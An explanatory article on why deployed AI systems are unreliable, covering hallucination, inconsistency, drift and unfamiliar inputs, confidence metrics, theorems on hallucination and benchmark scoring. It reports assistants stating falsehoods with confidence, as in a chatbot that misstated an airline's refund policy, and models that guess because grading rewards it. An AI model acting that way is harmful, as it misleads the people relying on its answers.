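# Hallucination, Inconsistency, Drift and Unfamiliar Inputs: How Deployed AI Systems Become Unreliable

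## What makes an AI system unreliable

An AI system is reliable to the extent that it works as its developer or user intends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines reliability in nearly the same way. A system that is right most of the time can still be unreliable. It may state falsehoods with confidence (hallucination), answer the same question differently on different occasions (inconsistency), get worse after release (drift), or fail on inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution failure).

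Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Bengio and colleagues judged that by February 2026 many kinds of failure had become rarer over the preceding year, though systems still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks.

Classical reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet carry over to AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions through software tools. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody has settled whether that counts as a failure. The range of requests is also open-ended, and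 the conditions shift whenever the surrounding software or data change.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains broad information but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

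Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, and, for tasks such as mathematics and code, reward answers that pass a program's checks. The material from pretraining and post-training makes up the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs and answers the model learned from. This distribution is very uneven. It contains the capital of France many times and a small airline's refund rules perhaps once.

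The model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. A component called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats on the longer text.

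*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer has asked about a refund and the vocabulary has four tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
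| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. If the decoder samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, the assistant denies the request in about one run in thirteen at temperature 2 and about one in a thousand at temperature 0.5. A decoder can instead always take the most probable token, which is what a temperature of zero usually means. This makes the output more repeatable, but the most probable token can still be false. This option is also not always available, because reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) do not let the user choose a temperature, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they set up their tests.

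Because every token becomes part of the input for the next, sampling one different token can change the rest of the answer. This may change the wording of a chatbot's reply or whether an agent issues a refund.

Most people and firms use models that run on the provider's servers. A firm's own software sends text to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the answer the same way. An airline, for example, might build its customer-service assistant on another company's model, adding its own instructions, policy documents and tools. The airline cannot inspect the model or control when it changes. The provider may make a silent update, altering the model or the serving software without changing the model's name or telling anyone.

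### Four failures of one assistant

Suppose an airline has built such an assistant, with access to the booking database and the power to issue refunds.

Hallucination occurs within a single answer, when an assistant presents as fact a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the source it should rest on. Rabanser and colleagues recount a similar case at Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline then refused him a refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot's answer had given no sign of doubt. Newer models do this too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked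 three popular models in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including an investment fund supposedly listed in New York.

Detecting inconsistency requires comparing at least two answers. In run-to-run inconsistency, the same input produces different outputs. For example, an airline's assistant might approve a refund request on three attempts and deny the same request on two. In prompt sensitivity, inputs that are worded differently but mean the same thing produce different outcomes. One customer might ask for a flight on "Friday morning" and get it, while another asks for "Friday AM" and gets a booking for the wrong day.

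Drift is a change over time that can start in the world or in the system. If an airline cuts its refund window from 90 days to 30 in March, its assistant may still quote 90 days in April. The assistant's behavior can also change when the airline has done nothing. For example, after an unannounced update, it may stop verifying callers' identities before opening their bookings.

In an out-of-distribution failure, a system performs worse on inputs unlike those in its training data. The assistant handles thousands of routine date changes in English, but its performance collapses when a message arrives in a language that is rare in the training data, about a journey on three carriers, one of them bankrupt. Bengio and colleagues list both less common languages and unusual problems among the known weaknesses of current systems. Image classifiers show a simpler form of the same problem when they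 mislabel a familiar object because the lighting or background has changed.

The four categories overlap because each describes failure from a different point of view. An engineer who compares April with February would call the outdated refund window drift. To a customer in April, it is a false statement made with confidence, and Bengio and colleagues classify outdated information as hallucination. A system can also easily make up an answer when its training data thinly covers the subject of a question.

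Answers that change from run to run are often guesses. If the assistant gives the refund window as 90, 60 and 30 days on three runs, at least two of the answers are wrong, and the third may be right only by luck. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) treats incompatible answers to one factual question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to support any of them. A model can also give the same wrong answer on every run if it has learned a common misconception.

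A customer who gets one answer from an airline's AI system on Monday and a different one on Tuesday cannot tell whether the cause is inconsistency or drift. If the airline asked the system the same question twenty times on each day and recorded the answers, it can distinguish the two by checking whether the answers vary as much within a day as they do between days.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

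In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that for language models the word instead means false content in answer to a question, often without any sign that it is fabricated. Researchers disagree about the rest of the definition.

One disagreement about hallucination is whether to judge an answer against its source or against the facts. Early work on text generation used the word for output that was unfaithful to a source the model had been given. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source, the usual test became whether the answer was true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses, as "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". If an airline's help page is out of date and its assistant repeats it accurately,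 the answer is faithful but false. If the assistant answers correctly from its training on a point the help page never mentions, the answer is true but lacks grounding, meaning that no given document or cited source supports it. An airline has reason to test for both problems because a test for one will miss the other.

Researchers also differ on whether a hallucination has to be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, say that it does, because a fluent falsehood, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 of the first authors, all but one said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four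 said that their own paper had done so. Without that separation, the same error count can include both an invented refund policy and an abstention (a response that declines to answer for lack of knowledge).

Some researchers would drop the word. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", and others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. Unfortunately "confabulation" has at least three meanings already:

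- *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one.
- Kim and colleagues use it for errors that survive every rewording and every decoding setting they try. The sotorasib answer would fall outside their category, because the model sometimes gets it right. They call that kind of error a "semantic illusion".
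- *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, applies it to fluent and plausible text with subtle factual mistakes.

The first two are close to opposites. A claim that some method "detects confabulations" means little until one knows whose definition it uses.

### What average accuracy hides

Two assistants can both be right 90% of the time but fail in different ways. The first handles 90 of 100 kinds of request perfectly and always fails on the other ten, all of which involve partner airlines. The second has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. A benchmark that runs every task once and reports the average gives both about the same score.

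If five customers make the same request, the first assistant gives all five the right answer for 90% of request types. With the second, the chance that all five get the right answer is 0.9^5, or 59%, and for ten customers it is 35%. The probability that a system succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task is called pass^k.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first pattern at equal accuracy because a fixed, identifiable set of failures permits targeted debugging and guardrails. The airline can send every partner-airline request to a person, which removes the remaining errors. No such rule exists for the second assistant, but asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 97%, provided that the errors really are independent. Repetition does not help the first assistant. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan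 describe accuracy as how often a system fails and reliability as how it fails.

The same 90% average can also hide the other failures. An assistant that is right on 98% of ordinary requests and 18% of unusual ones averages 90% if one request in ten is unusual. An assistant whose accuracy falls steadily from 95% in January to 85% in December also averages 90% over the year. The other 10% of responses may be abstentions, which delay the customer, or confident falsehoods, which can lead to a tribunal case.

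### Scoring confidence

If a system gave a trustworthy probability that each answer was correct, users could act on the answers with high probabilities and check the rest. An estimate of this probability can come from the model's token probabilities or from asking the model how sure it is.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because they are the same on wet and dry days.

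Three measures are standard:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Zero is best.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.
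- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it.

Here are three assistants that each give ten answers, seven of them right:

| Assistant | Confidence when right (7) | Confidence when wrong (3) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
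| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| Always 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.273 |
| Varies | 95% | 30% | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |

The third assistant's ECE comes from two bins. Seven answers at 95% confidence were all right, a gap of 5 points, and three at 30% were all wrong, a gap of 30 points, so the weighted average is (7 × 5 + 3 × 30) / 10 = 12.5 points. The assistant that always reports 70% confidence is the best calibrated, but the airline can't use that constant score to pick out the three wrong answers. With the third assistant, the airline can identify all three by setting a threshold anywhere between 30% and 95%. The third assistant also has by far the best Brier score.

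(Some papers flip the scales. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better throughout.)

A model may assign a low probability to an answer and still word it as plainly as "Paris is the capital of France." A customer in a chat window usually doesn't see that probability.

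## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models develop a tendency to guess during pretraining, and post-training reduces it but does not remove it. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also argue that the problem persists because of how developers grade finished models. Other researchers have looked inside models to find the point at which a model answers a question it should have declined.

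More training removes some kinds of error but not others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with pet photographs. A program can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog" reliably, but if it has to label them with the pets' birthdays, it will keep making mistakes however good it gets, because nothing in a photograph predicts a birthday. Spelling is like labeling cats and dogs, and large models rarely misspell, but giving an obscure person's date of birth is like labeling a photograph with a birthday.

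### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues link how often a model generates false text to how often it would err when tested on telling valid text from false.

The set of all plausible texts splits into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

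In the test, half of the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each item "valid" or "error". A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to any text. Label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then:

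err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

To define the last term, δ, let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of training text that does.

The proof counts the two ways of mislabelling a text:

- An error labelled "valid" makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates that same error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So the errors in T contribute to err at least twice what they contribute to err_iiv.
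- A valid text labelled "error" lies outside T. Twice the contribution of all such texts to err_iiv is the share of training text that lies outside T. The model's own output falls outside T equally often, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

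For example, the training text may never mention a particular person's birthday. One of the 365 possible dates is correct, so |V| = 1 and |E| = 364. A model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. T is empty, so δ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

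### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Suppose that 60% of a model's output falls in T but only 50% of real text does. Suppose also that we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is still 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which here is 0.1. Because the slope is positive, slightly reducing s would lower the loss, so the model has not finished training. The slope is zero only when δ is zero.

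This argument requires the model to be flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which is a mild requirement for a large network, but the model need not be accurate. One that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of 0. A low δ is a weaker form of calibration than a low expected calibration error because δ compares the model with reality at a single threshold.

There is also some direct evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

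### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the theorem leads to a bound that depends on the singleton rate, the share of mentions whose fact appears only once in the training text. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private citizens once each. The singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate estimates the chance that the next mention will be of something not yet in the sample, so there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to somebody new.

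If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, and the model is then asked about people in the same proportions as in that text, about 20% of the questions will concern birthdays it never saw. The training text holds no information about those birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues treat the true dates as if they were picked at random after training. No method of labelling dates "valid" or "error" can then do better than chance on those questions, so they add about 10 percentage points, half of their 20% share, to err_iiv. Theorem 1 doubles this amount, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

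The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, leaving 19%. With a million, they subtract about 12 points, leaving less than 8%, so the bound is informative only for very large training sets. The bound is also nearly the best possible, because a simple algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen and picks a random date for the rest has an error rate very close to sr.

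Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not fully fix this. The theorem already counts "I don't know" as a valid response, and a calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does. If the text gives a birthday for nine people in ten and "unknown" for the tenth, the model will give a date for about nine in ten of the people it has never encountered.

The "arbitrary facts" model is a strong idealisation. It assumes that every wrong answer was as likely as the right one, but a guess that an airline's refund window is 30 days has a fair chance of being true. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where there are several.

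Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts seen only once increased. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved hallucination in some cases, and the effect was largest where many facts appeared only once. Both results match the theorem's predictions, but such simulations are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model.

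Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Books and papers are mentioned in many places, such as personal pages, CVs and other papers' references, so few of their titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be at fault here, because it stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

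Counting letters is a clearer case. In May 2025, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, though the word has only one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly. A model can also repeat falsehoods from its training text, but the theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods.

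### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers use post-training in part to stop a model from filling gaps with guesses, but they have only partly succeeded. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

One explanation is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above 0. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will earn about 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, yet it will rank above a model that always abstains, which makes no false statements and earns 0 points.

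If a wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only if q is above one half. The same 1,000 guesses would now lose about 995 points.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show the models' scores under each rule, in points per 100 questions.

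| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | One-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

On accuracy, o4-mini is ahead, although it made more than three times as many false statements. With the penalty it is far behind. (A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat them both.)

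Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score badly, because a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Automated markers also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

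I find it hard to dispute the arithmetic, but how much hallucination it accounts for is another matter.

Nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of grading and compared the results. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence developers, who choose training data, methods and final models with scores in mind. Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it released a model that declines to answer most SimpleQA questions and scores lower as a result. Kalai and colleagues would rather remove the conflict between abstaining and scoring well by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. In their experiment, this made a method of abstaining improve scores under every penalty they tried.

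### A default refusal inside the model

Post-training gives a model a mechanism for declining to answer. Anthropic's researchers found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and described it in March 2025 in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They divided the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept, and traced how these features strengthen or weaken one another.

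The researchers' main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When they asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default because the user-assistant conversation format is enough to activate it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known entity" and "known answer" features activate and suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

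The researchers checked this by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

This may explain some hallucinations that occur without tampering. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less familiar researcher, Josh Batson, it declined without this intervention. Familiarity with the name seems to have been enough to make the model answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing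 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), once the model is committed to answering, it generates something plausible.

The evidence comes from a handful of questions to one model, and some of it does not fit the explanation. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions had a notable effect only when they were much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that instructing the model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature on a question the model can normally answer, so these features respond to more than missing knowledge.

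### Early commitment and late correction

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same decision in ten openly available models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used three sets of 1,000 questions: open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which was missing. Each set also had answerable questions for comparison.

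They used each model's token scores, before it produced a word, to measure whether it leaned towards answering or abstaining. The margin is the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer minus the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

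The margin predicted whether a question was answerable, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head (a component that moves information between words) and every MLP sublayer (one that processes each word's information in place). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close it. Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, while those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promote abstention. Together these made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components,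 ranging from 2.0% to 11.8% across models.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the components that promote answering tend to be in the earlier ones. By 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, more than twice as many components that promote answering had appeared as components that promote abstention. The model starts to favour answering first, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse this.

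Boosting the abstention components up to threefold cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised the share of answerable questions the models declined from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold boost did not eliminate wrongful answers. Boosting the answering components nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, which is the opposite of what would be expected if those components simply promoted answering. They interpret this to mean that the components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and AUROC did fall by 0.17 on average without them. The study covers only questions that have no available answer, so it does not address the case the singleton bound describes, such as a model giving the wrong date for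 a real birthday it never saw in training.

The two accounts differ about what happens by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is on until something familiar suppresses it, while the ten smaller models start out leaning towards an answer. Both accounts may be right, since the models and methods are different. In both accounts, the model contains a usable signal that it should decline, but other signals outweigh it.

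### Is hallucination inevitable?

That finding bears on an objection in *Incentives or Ontology* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), which argues that better grading cannot solve the problem because a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, always generates a continuation and cannot withhold one. On this view, the model produces "I don't know" as it would any other string of words, when the context resembles those where such words appeared, and nothing inside the model corresponds to ignorance.

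They are right that an abstention is more generated text, but a customer who reads "I don't know" has not been told anything false. The model must still abstain at the right times, but for that it needs only a signal that is statistically related to being wrong. An AUROC of 0.81 is far from perfect, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model has no such signal.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran an experiment in which they connected a model to a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. On questions about US rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. This is good evidence that outside checks are useful where a complete and correct database exists, but weak evidence that nothing else could work, since a filter that passes only confirmed answers is almost guaranteed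 to block every false one.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a more formal case, and conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Their central proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor. List all the models, and list all the possible questions. Now define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. (They add that each model is wrong infinitely often. The index in their printed proof reaches each model only once, but a list that returns to every model again and again would repair it.)

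The truth in this proof is a function built to contradict the models, not a pre-existing fact about refunds or birthdays. The proof also counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

Another proof concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer it for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on it, a lookup table could correct them, and the model and table together would be the algorithm Turing ruled out. Any model that has to answer yes or no each time must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. A system that is allowed to say "I don't know" could avoid mistakes by running each program for an hour and answering "yes" if it finished and "I don't know" otherwise.

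The results need different assumptions, and abstention affects them differently:

| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of allowing "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 and the singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Calibration (small δ) and many more plausible errors than valid answers; for the singleton bound, also random and unrelated facts | Already allowed; a model escapes by abstaining more than its training text does, which makes δ large |
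| Diagonalisation (Mohsin and colleagues) | A truth defined against a list of models | No longer holds if an abstention is not an error |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | A yes or no for every program | A model can avoid all errors by declining |
| Finite capacity (Mohsin and colleagues) | A model of fixed size that must reproduce functions too complex for it to store | A model can decline what it has not stored |
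| Learning unrelated yes-or-no facts (Mohsin and colleagues) | No pattern among the facts, and an answer to every question | A model can decline the facts it has not seen |

Before either of these critiques appeared, Kalai and colleagues had written in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it looks much like the Licensing Oracle. Such a program cannot be calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1. If a model always replies "I don't know" about a birthday when its training text would have given a date, all of its output falls in T and none of the training text does, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. Post-training can move a model in this direction because the model no longer has to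 match the distribution of its training text.

A model can therefore avoid falsehoods altogether, but if it does so by abstaining, it may not be much use. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Access to a search engine does not remove the problem, because when a search finds no clear answer, the grading still favours a guess.

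Abstaining correctly is not necessarily easier for a more capable model. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate its chance of answering each one correctly.

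## How hallucination is measured

A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a set of requests for long answers about well-documented topics. On their own benchmark, which covers more obscure material and demands citations, the same models had rates of 65% to 85%. The models had no web access in either case. The tests differ in their questions, what counts as an error, and the denominator used to calculate the rate.

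### Short questions from memory

In the simplest kind of test, called closed-book, the model must answer a short factual question from what it learned in training, without documents or web search. A second model, the grader, compares the answer with a reference answer.

SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 such questions on subjects like politics, sport and music. Google built it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and improving the answer key. The research group Epoch AI also runs the test, and its write-up, *SimpleQA Verified*, describes how the grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

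*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a larger and more specialised benchmark, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted.

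If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three AA-Omniscience measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. Google's own score for SimpleQA Verified, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted.

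Here are four imaginary models on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | F1 | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57% | 59% | +20 | 86% |
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 65% | +45 | 10% |
| Expert | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 95% | +90 | 100% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

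The model that guesses scores higher on accuracy than the cautious model, though it makes more than seven times as many false statements. The cautious model scores better on the other measures.

The hallucination rate can make a better model look worse. The expert makes no more false statements than the cautious model and answers nearly twice as many questions correctly, yet its rate is 100% because it answered all five questions it could not get right instead of abstaining. A model's rate can also get worse when it learns something. If the cautious model learned the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 10% to 50%, even though it made the same number of false statements.

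F1 discourages guessing more than accuracy, which rewards any guess, but less than the net score, which rewards only guesses that are more likely right than wrong. A guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half of the model's current F1. The cautious model has an F1 of 65%, so even a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right would raise its F1, and only wilder guesses are discouraged.

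Epoch AI scores models by plain accuracy, and since August 2026 it has told them to give their best guess because there is no penalty for being wrong. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With it, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested, which shows how easily one sentence in a prompt can change how often models decline to answer. The results now measure how much a model can recall, and they don't show whether it would decline questions it can't answer correctly.

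### The scores in late 2026

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.1 would score higher than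 Gemini 4 Carbon only if the deduction were less than about half a point.

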